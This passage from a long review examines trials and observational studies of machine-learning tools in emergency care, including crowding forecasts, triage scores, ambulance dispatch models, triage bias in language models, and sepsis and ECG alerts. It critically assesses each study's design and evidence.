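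The Dutch model also lacked data on boarding patients, which ought to help since slow departures from the department were the reason for more than a third of the diversions. Schippers and colleagues had planned to include the number of boarding patients and how long they had boarded, but the hospital did not reliably record when doctors decided to admit them.

Vural, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Forecasting Prototype for Emergency Department Boarding Time*, forecast the average boarding time of the patients present, 6 to 24 hours ahead, at a US hospital where boarding averaged over ten hours. The best models were off by 94 minutes at six hours ahead and 157 minutes at 24. As with forecasts of individual waits, the errors were largest when boarding was longest, reaching 187 minutes at six hours ahead and 390 minutes at 24 in the worst 1% or so of hours.

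### What happened when staff saw the scores

The Mayo Clinic tested an admission forecast with staff at its hospital in Rochester, Minnesota, in 2023. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of a paper by Alexander Ryu and colleagues in *Nature Communications*, describes the design and results. A model estimated each patient's chance of admission at triage and updated it every 15 minutes. The scores appeared on the patient list used by the medical officer of the day and by a team that helps decide where patients go next. For 11 months, the researchers alternated between showing the scores for two weeks and then hiding them for two weeks.

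This design is much stronger than a single before-and-after comparison because each fortnight with scores can be compared with a neighbouring fortnight without them, in the same season and with many of the same staff. Over 54,394 visits, the median stay was 12 minutes (4%) shorter when staff could see the scores, at 291 minutes rather than 303. The share of patients who returned within 72 hours did not rise, although the hospital would not have known about any who went elsewhere.

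The 12-minute difference in length of stay is promising but not settled. The main outcome, the number of patients the team sent home each day, did not change. Length of stay was one of several secondary outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will differ by chance.

The number of visits also makes the result look more certain than it is. The registry entry, *A Study of Emergency Department AI Prediction Impact* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), lists 141 days with scores and 141 without, or about ten fortnights of each. One bad fortnight on the wards lengthens thousands of stays, so those stays are not independent. If the analysis treated them as independent, the reported p-value of less than 0.001 overstates the evidence.

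It isn't clear how the scores would have saved time, either. The team did not send more patients home, and most emergency clinicians found the scores neither helpful nor harmful. Hospitalists, the doctors who care for patients on the wards, liked the scores more, so they may have started arranging some admissions earlier.

If the effect is real, it is small but takes few resources to achieve. About 163 of the included patients arrived each day, and if each stayed 12 minutes less, the department would have between one and two fewer patients at a time, on average.

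Mayo has run an admission model at six of its emergency departments, ranging from a large referral centre to two very small rural hospitals. In *Real-World Performance of Emergency Department Admission Prediction AI Model*, Ryu, Hinton and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.86 across the six. Even with similar accuracy, the model may save less time at a small hospital, because there may be no separate team to act on the scores.

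### A model turned into a simple rule

Doctors at Mayo Clinic Arizona, in Phoenix, used a forecast without showing staff any scores. Their department sees some patients in a vertical pathway, where a doctor assesses them in a chair and they get a bed only if they need one. Before the study, doctors used their own judgment to choose these patients.

Hodgson, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Emergency Department Vertical Patient Flow Optimization*, trained a random forest on 49,350 earlier visits to predict whether a new patient would need a bed. They put its predictions into a queueing model that accounted for patients who start in a chair but have to move to a bed, and for patients who keep others waiting by taking a bed they don't need. They used the model to find the threshold for choosing between a chair and a bed that wasted the least time. This threshold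 changed with how busy the department was.

The researchers then reduced all this to a decision tree that staff could follow on paper:

- Patients at ESI level 4 or 5 go to the vertical pathway.
- Patients at ESI level 3 go there if they have a skin, urinary or eye problem.
- When the department is full, anyone in the waiting room can go there.

The tree agreed with the queueing model's best choice in over 95% of cases. Staff could therefore use the machine-learning results without new software, and doctors could see why a patient was going to a chair.

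The trial ran for 13 weeks from February to April 2024, with about five weeks of the old practice, three weeks of training and five weeks of the new rule. The average stay fell by 10.75 minutes, or 4.15%. Estimates of the reduction ranged from 7.5 to 11.9 minutes after adjustment for patients' urgency, staffing and crowding. Returns within 72 hours did not rise. *Vertical Patient Streaming in Emergency Departments* (Feizi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and the queueing theory in more detail, and HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026) gives the reduction as 11 minutes.

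The evidence is weaker than in Rochester because there was no concurrent comparison group. The end of winter may explain part of the fall, and staff may work faster for a while after three weeks of training. The analysis could not adjust for the month or the day of the week. It adjusted for the number of patients waiting, but the new rule may have changed that number, so the adjusted figures do not isolate the rule's effect.

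It's also doubtful how much of the improvement came from machine learning. The least obvious part of the rule was picking out level 3 patients with skin, urinary or eye problems for the vertical pathway, but only 8.64% of them went there. Nurses had more success with level 4 and 5 patients, whom an experienced nurse might well have sent to a chair without a model. Most of the improvement may have come from simply having an agreed rule.

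Healthcare Innovation's *Triage Protocol Shows Promise in Easing ED Overcrowding* reports that researchers estimate a department with 40,000 patients a year could recover nearly 6,800 bed-hours, enough for about 2,000 more patients. That is roughly ten minutes for each of the 40,000. But time saved at 4 am, when beds are empty, doesn't make room for patients at 6 pm, so the real gain in capacity is probably smaller.

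### Larger claims and missing trials

Some hospitals claim far larger effects. Children's National Hospital in Washington, D.C., claims that the number of patients who left without being seen fell by 70%, and King Faisal Specialist Hospital in Saudi Arabia claims in a press release that the time to see a physician fell by 42%. Press releases are promotional, and percentages are hard to interpret without the starting figures, the dates and a comparison group.

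An emergency department can also easily shorten the time to a physician without shortening the visit. If a doctor speaks briefly to each patient at triage, the recorded wait ends there, but the patient may then sit for three hours before a room is free. Neither claim should be given as much weight as the 12-minute result from Rochester, where researchers repeatedly switched the scores on and off.

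Most models are never tested on patients. Wang and colleagues found that most of the 32 studies they reviewed used old records from a single hospital, and that few tested the model at another hospital or on data from a later period. The studies rarely put a model into use or measured its effect on delays, costs or patients' health. The review covers 2020 to 2024, so it leaves out the Arizona trial, but a few newer trials do not change this overall pattern much.

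Randomised trials would help settle whether these tools save time. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry *Transforming ED Throughput With AI Driven Clinical Decision Support System* describes a completed randomised crossover trial at National Taiwan University Hospital, in which 16 doctors treated 4,016 patients with or without a model's predictions about diagnosis and prognosis. No results appear to have been published.

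### Why a correct forecast can change nothing

In the earlier example, boarding patients occupy eight of the department's 20 rooms. Five patients arrive each hour, staff can take in four, and a queue starts to grow at noon. Suppose the manager has a perfect forecast of this at 11 am.

If the manager calls in another doctor, the queue may grow just as fast, because all 12 remaining rooms are full and the doctor has nowhere to examine new patients. An extra doctor helps only if the patients in those rooms are waiting for a doctor, rather than for a scan or a blood result.

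If the wards instead take four of the boarding patients at 2 pm, the department has 16 rooms and can take in 5.3 patients an hour. The queue peaks at two people and disappears by 8 pm. If the wards wait until 6 pm, when the problem is obvious, six people are already waiting, and at the same rates the queue would take 18 hours to clear. The forecast helps a lot here, but only because the wards had four beds to give. If they have none until the evening, the queue still reaches six, even though the manager predicted it correctly.

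Hospitals can create some room at short notice. Many American hospitals have a full capacity protocol, a plan to open overflow areas, speed up discharges and move staff. Vural and colleagues note that hospitals typically start it only after the department is overcrowded, so an earlier trigger could help. In Tampere, when crowding rises above a set level, the supervising doctor must call in staff, and other care facilities must accept patients even if they are nominally full. Tuominen and colleagues want forecasts to trigger these steps sooner, because the steps take time to work.

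Each of these steps has drawbacks, and a hospital that acts on a forecast accepts them before it knows whether the crowding will come. In Tampere, more than half of the 8 am warnings would have been false. On those days, the hospital would have called in staff who had little to do and pushed patients into facilities that were already full. A sensible hospital would match the step to how reliable the warning is. It might ask the wards at 8 am to bring forward discharges already due that day, and wait for the more reliable 1 pm forecast before calling in staff from home.

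## Using predicted risk to decide who is seen first

A triage model changes the order in which patients get the rooms and doctors already available, whereas a crowding forecast can prompt a hospital to bring in more staff or free more beds. A triage model therefore helps only if the patients it moves forward gain more than the others lose. Researchers have tried such models on real patients in a large before-and-after study and two randomised trials. The effects were modest at best, and none of the three studies showed that fewer patients died.

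### From vital signs to a triage level

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed a triage model called TriageGO, which the medical device company Radiometer sells. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. The nurse records the patient's age, sex, means of arrival, main complaint, current medical problems and vital signs. Models fitted to that hospital's own records then estimate three risks:

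- critical care, meaning admission to intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department's care
- admission to the hospital

The program compares these risks with set thresholds. Patients with a high enough risk of critical care or emergency surgery get level 1 or 2. The rest get level 3, 4 or 5, depending on their chance of admission.

Suppose the threshold for level 2 is a 5% risk of critical care. A breathless 70-year-old with a pulse of 115 might have a 12% risk, so the program recommends level 2. A 30-year-old with mild stomach pain and normal vital signs might have a 0.3% risk of critical care and a 6% chance of admission, so the program recommends level 4. The recommendation appears within seconds, with a short explanation of which inputs raised or lowered the patient's risk. The nurse can accept the recommendation or choose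 another level.

TriageGO's lower levels differ slightly in meaning from the ESI's. The ESI assigns them by how many resources a patient is expected to need, so the 30-year-old gets level 3 if the nurse expects a blood test and a scan. TriageGO uses the chance of admission instead, so it can recommend a less urgent level for someone who needs several tests but will almost certainly go home.

### What other patients lose

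In the earlier example of a queue, six people are waiting and staff call one in every 15 minutes, so the next arrival waits 90 minutes. If staff move her to the front because a model predicts she is at high risk, she saves 90 minutes and each of the other six waits 15 minutes longer. Those delays add up to 90 minutes, so the total waiting time is unchanged. Moving her forward is worthwhile if each minute of delay is more dangerous for her than for them. If the prediction is wrong, the other six wait longer without good reason, and one of them may be about to deteriorate.

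The more patients the model moves forward, the longer everyone else waits. Staff in this department can take in four patients an hour. If two of those places go to patients whom the model has moved forward, staff can take in only two of the other patients an hour, half the usual rate.

Lowering a patient's urgency level can help other patients too, because many departments treat level 4 and 5 patients in a separate fast-track area, where they don't take up rooms that sicker patients need. According to Levin and colleagues, level 3 patients typically wait longest because they are neither urgent enough to go first nor simple enough for the fast track.

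### TriageGO at three departments

*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) evaluated TriageGO in three departments of one American health system. It compared visits in the 180 days before and after each department introduced the tool, 174,648 visits in all. The table combines its results with figures from Levin and colleagues' analysis of the same visits.

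| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critical care patients rated high-urgency | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Emergency surgery patients rated high-urgency | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| All patients at level 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
| All patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| All patients at level 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median time to a care area | 12 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Median length of stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

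After the change, nurses gave too low a level to 16.9% of the patients who went on to need critical care, down from 21.2%. The published counts imply that the number of patients given an urgent level (1 or 2) went from 22,769 to 22,721, although visits rose by 9%. If the tool had simply made nurses more cautious, that number would have gone up.

Patients who needed emergency surgery did no better, and about six in ten still got level 3 or below. One possible reason is that someone with early appendicitis can have nearly normal vital signs, which give the model little evidence of urgency.

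The biggest difference was in the less urgent levels. More than a third of patients got level 4 or 5 after the change, compared with about a quarter before, and many of them could go to the fast track. This may explain much of the 15.6-minute reduction in length of stay, which was adjusted for other differences between the two periods. The share of patients who left before staff decided where they should go next hardly changed, from 2.3% to 2.2%.

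Because the study was not randomised, it's hard to know how much of this the tool caused. The departments introduced it one at a time between May 2021 and April 2023. If the 180-day periods fell immediately before and after each launch, the study compared a winter with the following summer at the first and last departments. At the first, that was the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when fewer people than usual may have come in. Levin and colleagues attribute a 9.6% rise in completed visits to the tool's efficiency, but patients returning after the pandemic could account for some of it. They acknowledge that unmeasured differences may have affected the results.

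The evaluators also have a financial interest in the tool. Danaher, which owns Radiometer, funded the economic evaluation by Levin and colleagues. Scott Levin and Jeremiah Hinson work for a Danaher subsidiary and are entitled to royalties from the technology, and Hinson is also an author of the 2025 study. Andrew Taylor, who led that study, reports research funding from another Danaher subsidiary. An independent team has more reason to look for other explanations of a good result, though these interests don't make the numbers wrong.

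The results of the economic evaluation depend heavily on how it treats costs. Levin and colleagues estimate that the hospitals' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most costs stay the same when more patients come, but by only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same amount. For a 5% gain in efficiency at a department with more demand than it can meet, a hospital could pay up to $66.02 per visit for the tool under the first assumption and $4.69 under the second. Both figures assume that the department fills the time it saves with additional paying patients.

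### An accurate score that changed one treatment plan

The MARS-ED trial, which van Dam and colleagues published in *Nature Communications* in December 2025, tested a score called RISKINDEX at a hospital in Maastricht. The score uses a patient's age, sex and routine blood results to predict the risk of death within 31 days. A computer randomly assigned 1,303 adults treated by internal medicine specialists to usual care, either alone or with the score shown to their doctor.

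The score ranked patients better than their doctors did. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.76 for doctors' own ratings of how ill the patient was and between 0.65 and 0.75 for three standard scores. Yet doctors changed the treatment plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar in the two groups, and 45 patients died in each.

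The timing of the score probably explains much of this. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) specifies that doctors see the score only after a complete assessment of the patient. By then they had a preliminary plan, and a doctor who has already arranged to admit someone has little reason to reconsider because of a high score.

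For 26.6% of patients, about 170 people, the score was higher than the doctors expected, but at most one of those patients got a different plan. Agreement with their own judgment was therefore not the only reason the doctors ignored the score. Another likely reason is that doctors can't decide what to do from a risk of death alone. A score may be high because of a treatable infection or because of advanced cancer, which call for very different responses. The subgroup of doctors who rated the score's added value rated it low.

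The trial's design may also have hidden part of any effect. Doctors in both groups had to say whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days, which could have made doctors in the comparison group think harder about risk than usual. The trial was a pilot, far too small to show whether the score saves lives. Its results are compatible with a death rate nearly three percentage points higher or lower among patients whose doctors saw the score.

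MARS-ED also didn't test the score as a way to decide who is seen first. RISKINDEX needs at least four blood results from the first two hours of the visit, so it isn't available when the triage nurse sets the level. The trial is good evidence against showing doctors a general risk of death after they have made a plan, but weaker evidence about tools like TriageGO, whose recommendation appears while the nurse is still choosing the level and corresponds to a specific action.

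### Which caller gets the next ambulance

Ambulance dispatchers choose between patients even more directly than triage nurses, because when several callers are waiting and one ambulance becomes free, one caller gets it and the others wait longer. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports MADLAD, a trial of a model for this decision in two Swedish regions. The trial covered only callers whom a nurse had already judged not to need lights and sirens, because a wrong choice is less dangerous for them.

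The model estimated four outcomes from the caller's answers and the notes on the call, then combined them into a single score:

- abnormal findings when the ambulance crew first assessed the patient (weight 4)
- transport to hospital with lights and sirens (weight 2)
- treatment by the ambulance crew (weight 1)
- admission to hospital within 72 hours or death within 30 days (weight 1)

Each time dispatchers had to choose between callers, a computer determined at random whether to show them which caller had the highest score. They then consulted the nurses who had taken the calls and sent the ambulance to whichever patient they thought needed it most.

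The researchers judged each choice using the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. The ambulance crew normally measured these, so the result did not depend on the model's or the dispatcher's opinion. In 1,245 situations, the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS 68.3% of the time when dispatchers saw the model's choice, and 62.5% when they did not. Ties counted as correct, so choosing at random would have achieved 55.7%. Dispatchers therefore beat chance by only 6.8 percentage points on their own and by 12.6 points with the model.

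The improvement is promising but statistically uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00 (no effect) to 1.63, and the p-value was 0.047. Spangler and colleagues estimated some missing vital signs with a method that uses random numbers, and they warn that different random numbers could make the result non-significant. They also stopped the study before reaching the planned 1,500 situations because it had to go into a doctoral thesis.

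Dispatchers may have interfered with the randomisation too. The final analysis included 660 situations with the model's choice and 585 without it. The researchers excluded another 350 in which the dispatcher ran a new comparison before sending an ambulance, and 200 of those had first been assigned to the group without the model. Some dispatchers apparently reran the comparison hoping to see the model's choice. The patients in the two groups were similar, so this probably did not bias the result much.

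The median wait for an ambulance was 45 minutes in both groups. For the patients dispatchers put first, it was 29 minutes with the model and 32 without. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but it fits the idea that a triage tool mainly changes who waits. They did not test whether the patients who waited longer were harmed.

### When staff follow a score

A tool's effect depends on which recommendations staff follow as well as how accurate it is. Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who often agreed with TriageGO did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed did worse. A nurse can beat the tool only by overriding it in the right cases, such as when a patient with normal vital signs is grey and sweating. But the finding does not prove that nurses would improve by agreeing more, since skilled nurses may often agree with a good model because both identify the same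 sick patients.

In MADLAD, dispatchers who saw the model's choice picked the same patient 80.9% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those who could not see it, so the display influenced their decisions. According to a later analysis, always following the model would have sent the ambulance to the patient with the highest NEWS in 72.2% of situations, compared with the actual 68.3%.

Dispatchers also made little use of the display's colour code, in which red meant the model was more confident and orange meant it was less confident. The model picked the patient with the highest NEWS in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones, but dispatchers followed it about equally often in both (81.7% and 80.3%). If they had followed every red recommendation and used their own judgment for the rest, they would have picked that patient in 71.8% of cases, almost as often as if they had always followed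 the model. They might have done this if they had known how often the model was right for each colour.

Staff can also disregard a tool so often that it has no measurable effect. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), a model analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. Spangler and colleagues note that this randomised trial found no effect, and that its researchers attributed this to dispatchers not acting on the alerts. The model was also unavailable for about a quarter of calls. Of 5,242 alerts, only 654 (one in eight) entered the final analysis, which required a matching cardiac arrest in the Danish register. The researchers excluded some alerts for other reasons, but if many were false, dispatchers had good reason to doubt them.

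### More cases found, more false alarms

Ashour and colleagues reviewed 27 triage studies. They could not combine the calibration results, but they could combine some of the results on discrimination. Four studies of adults who deteriorated or needed critical care gave a pooled AUROC of 0.874. The studies differed so much that a similar study elsewhere could plausibly find anything from 0.80 to 0.92. In four direct comparisons, the models' AUROCs were 0.065 to 0.120 higher than those of the comparison methods.

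The review also projected that, per 10,000 visits, hospitals using such models might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses and wrongly treat 45 to 120 more patients as urgent. For a department with 40,000 visits a year, that would mean 48 to 152 more critical illnesses found and 180 to 480 more false alarms, or up to about nine more a week.

Each additional case found would bring between one and ten false alarms, depending on which ends of the two ranges are paired. By the threshold formula, ten false alarms are acceptable only if missing a critical illness is at least ten times as harmful as moving someone forward needlessly. Many doctors would probably accept ten false alarms when a room is free, but perhaps not when each needless move delays six other people.

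These projections depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where hospitals set their thresholds. In the TriageGO study, nurses identified more of the patients who needed critical care without rating patients as more urgent overall, which suggests that extra false alarms are not inevitable.

### Errors that fall on some patients more than others

Nurses already make more triage mistakes with some groups of patients. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which about a third of high-urgency patients received the wrong triage level. Black men were 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a level.

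A model that learns from nurses' past decisions can also learn these mistakes. In *Uncovering Judgment Biases in Emergency Triage* (2025), Guerra-Adames, Avalos-Fernandez and colleagues trained four language models on real emergency department records, then changed only the patient's sex in the triage notes. The models rated the same condition as less severe when the patient was a woman. TriageGO learns from what happened to patients rather than from the triage levels nurses assigned, so it doesn't copy this kind of mistake directly. But doctors decide whom to admit and whom to send to intensive care, so bias in those decisions can still enter the model.

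An average can hide differences in error rates between groups, as in the earlier example of patients who need an interpreter. Nurses in the TriageGO study rated 83.1% of critical care patients as high-urgency after the change, but that share could be much lower in a small group of these patients.

Much of the recent research on unequal triage concerns language models, which can process notes written in ordinary words. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Mount Sinai flags AI bias in clinical decision-making* that researchers gave nine of these models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient profiles. The models sometimes assigned different triage priorities to patients with identical clinical details. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) compared ten models on children's cases and found that neither size nor medical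 training guaranteed less bias. In most tests, a fairly small model that the researchers had trained further was the least sensitive to irrelevant details. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing data and changes in the patient population better than conventional machine learning did, but they also found bias by sex and race.

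Tests with made-up patient profiles can show that a model's recommendation changes, but not which recommendation is right. To address this, Jarrett and colleagues used real records from Stanford and from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts in *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). They paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated, and asked three language models which patient should be seen first. With neutral clinical information, all three models chose correctly well above chance, according to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026).

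The researchers then added a single detail to the record of the patient who would deteriorate. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor turned the model's choice away from that patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and adding a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. "Established patient with multiple chronic conditions" caused fewer of these changes than "17 visits in the past 12 months", and across all such pairs the stigmatising version was worse by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful change.

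Those percentages show how easily a label can displace a correct choice, but not how often this would happen in a real waiting room, where patients who stay well might also have the label. The highest percentages come from the worst combinations of model and hospital, and the models compared only two patients at a time. Still, staff already tend to take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously, so a nurse may be less likely to notice when a model wrongly puts them last.

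Numerical models that use written notes can pick up the same wording. Of the 2,367 inputs to the MADLAD model, 1,432 are words or pairs of words from the notes on the call. Spangler and colleagues found that once they accounted for the model's score, age and sex did not help predict a patient's NEWS, which is reassuring. Fever and breathing difficulty did help, so the model's scores were systematically off for patients with those complaints. The researchers did not check whether describing the same caller in different words would change who got the ambulance.

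## Studies that report fewer deaths

Several studies report that fewer patients died after a hospital introduced an alert based on a forecast. Most of these alerts are for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis is hard to recognise early, and antibiotics and fluids work better the sooner a patient gets them, so an early warning could save lives. Supporters of forecasting also argue that using forecasts to shorten waits must save lives, because death rates are higher when waits are long and departments are crowded.

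Two large randomised trials found fewer deaths, but one tested alerts based on heart tracings and the other tested a simple rule on hospital wards. The evidence for machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency departments is weaker, and nobody has shown that saving a few minutes per visit prevents deaths.

### A sepsis alert in San Diego

*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a neural network called COMPOSER at two emergency departments in San Diego. Every hour, COMPOSER uses vital signs, blood results, age, sex, existing illnesses and medicines to estimate each patient's risk of developing sepsis within the next four hours. In earlier work, its AUROC in emergency departments was about 0.94. The team set the threshold to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and at that setting only about 20% of the model's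 positive predictions had been correct.

COMPOSER also checks how closely a patient's data resemble the data it learned from. If the resemblance is too weak, as can happen with a mistyped temperature or very unusual blood results, the program labels the case "indeterminate" instead of relying on the score. The developers had previously reported that this cut false alarms by 75%. But an unusual patient who really has sepsis may get no warning.

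The alert appears when a nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold, and it lists the main reasons for the score. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that they will notify a doctor immediately. The team chose to alert nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may have 15 to 20 patients at once. Together, the nurses received an average of 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and chose to notify a doctor for more than half.

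The researchers compared 5,065 sepsis patients in the 705 days before the alert was launched in December 2022 with 1,152 in the 145 days after. They also used a statistical model to estimate what would have happened in those 145 days without the alert.

| | Before | Expected without the alert | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received all the recommended early treatment | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
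| Received antibiotics on time | 82.8% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
| Went to intensive care | 32.6% | 32.5% | 31.8% |

In the study, the death rate fell from 10.3% to 9.5%, or 0.8 percentage points. That is about nine fewer deaths among 1,152 patients, and on a simple test a difference that small could easily be chance (p is about 0.4). The study reports a larger fall of 1.9 points, or 17%, which would mean 22 lives saved in five months, because it compares the 9.5% with the 11.4% predicted by a statistical model.

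Estimating the death rate expected without the alert was reasonable, because the alert ran from December to April, when sepsis patients tend to do worse. A comparison with the average of the previous two years would be biased against the alert. The statistical model allowed for the season, recent trends, the number of visits, Covid infections, and patients' age, sex and illnesses. But it had only 23 months of earlier data, with just two winters, both during the pandemic. Patients' age, existing illnesses and organ damage hardly changed between the two periods, so the higher expected death rate probably came mostly from the season and the trend, which are hard to estimate from two unusual winters. The 95% interval for the expected rate was 9.8% to 13.0%, and the actual rate was only just below 9.8%.

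Deaths fell significantly at the hospital that serves many poorer patients, but not at the specialist referral centre. Both departments used the alert throughout, so the study had no comparison group from the same months.

It's hard to see how the alert alone could have saved 22 people. Nurses received about 1,100 alerts during the study. If 20% were correct, as in the earlier work, only about 220 patients with sepsis triggered one. At a death rate of 11.4%, about 25 of them would have died without the alert, so it would have had to save nearly all of those 25. The live alerts may have been more accurate. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis, which would help patients who never triggered an alert. But the share of patients who got antibiotics on time was only 1.8 percentage points higher than expected, or about 21 more people.

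Boussina and colleagues suggest that faster antibiotics may explain the fall in deaths, because patients got antibiotics sooner when the nurse chose to notify a doctor. But patients got them about as soon when the nurse answered that treatment was already under way, so the nurse's answer may mainly reflect how obvious the infection was.

The researchers did not measure harm to patients who turned out not to have sepsis. If most alerts were false, those patients were most of the people the alert affected. Some may have been given antibiotics they did not need, which can cause side effects and lead to resistant bacteria. Each false alarm also takes up a nurse's time.

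### How a death rate can fall without anyone being saved

A hospital can lower its death rate from sepsis just by diagnosing more mild cases. Suppose 103 of a department's 1,000 sepsis patients die, a rate of 10.3%. The department then introduces an alert, and staff recognise another 100 mild cases that they would previously have missed. Two of these patients die, as they would have without the alert. Although the alert has prevented no deaths, the recorded rate falls to 9.5% (105 of 1,100 patients), the same fall as in San Diego.

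This could have happened in San Diego because the researchers' definition of sepsis depended partly on what staff did. A patient counted only if staff ordered a blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics, and the patient's organ function was getting worse. An alert that prompts staff to order cultures and antibiotics can therefore change who counts as having sepsis. The number of sepsis patients rose by about 11%, from 7.2 a day before the launch to 7.9 a day after it.

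Winter infections could also explain that rise. The four-day rule excludes patients whose doctors quickly stopped the antibiotics, which should keep out many of the mildest cases. The typical patient was also about as ill as before, judging by the median organ-damage score and the median level of lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe sepsis. But adding 10% more mild cases could leave both medians almost unchanged.

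Counting deaths per day avoids most of this problem, because mild cases add few deaths. The published rates imply about 0.74 deaths a day among sepsis patients before the launch and 0.75 after it, so there was no improvement by this measure. However, this comparison is biased against the alert, because more deaths would be expected in winter.

A randomised trial can solve both problems if the computer runs the model for every patient but shows alerts for only half. The researchers then compare all the patients whose scores crossed the threshold, whatever their eventual diagnosis.

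### Prompt and late answers to the TREWS alert

The best-known claim about a sepsis alert concerns the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which began at Johns Hopkins University. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes* (Adams et al., 2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

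Adams and colleagues compared patients whose TREWS alerts were answered promptly with patients whose alerts were answered late or not at all. Because all of these patients had alerts, the comparison does not show what happens when a hospital introduces TREWS. Scientific American's *Algorithm That Detects Sepsis Cut Deaths by Nearly 20 Percent* nevertheless treats the difference in deaths as the effect of the algorithm.

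Patients whose alerts are answered late may already differ from those whose alerts are answered promptly. Suppose there are 1,000 patients with a fever and an obvious infection, 10% of whom will die, and 1,000 with a confusing mixture of problems, 25% of whom will die. Staff confirm 80% of the alerts for the obvious cases within three hours, but 40% of those for the confusing ones. Suppose also that a prompt answer does not affect survival.

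| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt answer | 800 | 400 | 180 | 15% |
| Late answer or none | 200 | 600 | 170 | 21% |

The death rate is about six percentage points lower when alerts are answered promptly, even though answering alerts saved no one. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how ill patients were and how they presented, which should remove part of such a difference. But they could adjust only for what was in the records, and a doctor may hesitate for unrecorded reasons. Crowding adds to the problem because staff on a busy night may answer alerts late and also give worse care in other ways.

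*Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* compared sepsis patients at four American teaching hospitals who received all the officially recommended treatment on time with those who did not. Patients with complicated presentations were less likely to receive all of it on time, and once the researchers accounted for this, the two groups' death rates no longer differed clearly.

The bias could also go the other way. If staff respond fastest to patients who look close to death, quick responses to alerts will seem less useful than they are. The TREWS study may therefore have found a real benefit, but its design can't show how large it was. Suchi Saria, who led the research, founded and runs Bayesian Health, the company that develops TREWS.

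Even without randomisation, studies can make better comparisons than prompt cases against late ones. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML-Enabled Interventions* describes a study in which Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. If the threshold is 60, a patient who scores 60 triggers the alert and one who scores 59 does not, though they are about equally ill. Any sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is therefore probably due to the alert. In that study, a deterioration alert followed by a short meeting of the nurse and doctor was associated with a 10.4-percentage-point reduction in the share of patients whose care had to be escalated. The result applies only to patients near the threshold, who are not the ones at highest risk.

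### A randomised trial of heart-tracing alerts

The strongest evidence that a machine-learning alert can reduce deaths comes from a trial in Taiwan, reported in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The trial randomised 15,965 patients in emergency departments and on wards, treated by 39 doctors. A neural network used only each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate their risk of dying.

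For patients in the alert group, doctors received a report on the tracing. If a patient's risk was higher than that of 95% of a reference population, the doctors also received a warning, which arrived by text message within minutes, according to the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023). The hospitals' patients were sicker than the reference population, so about 10% of them were above this threshold. Doctors treating the comparison group had only their own reading of the tracing.

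Within 90 days, 3.6% of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3% of the comparison group. That is about one fewer death for every 140 patients in the alert group. The hazard ratio, which compares the two groups' death rates over time, was 0.83. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true reduction in the death rate could be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

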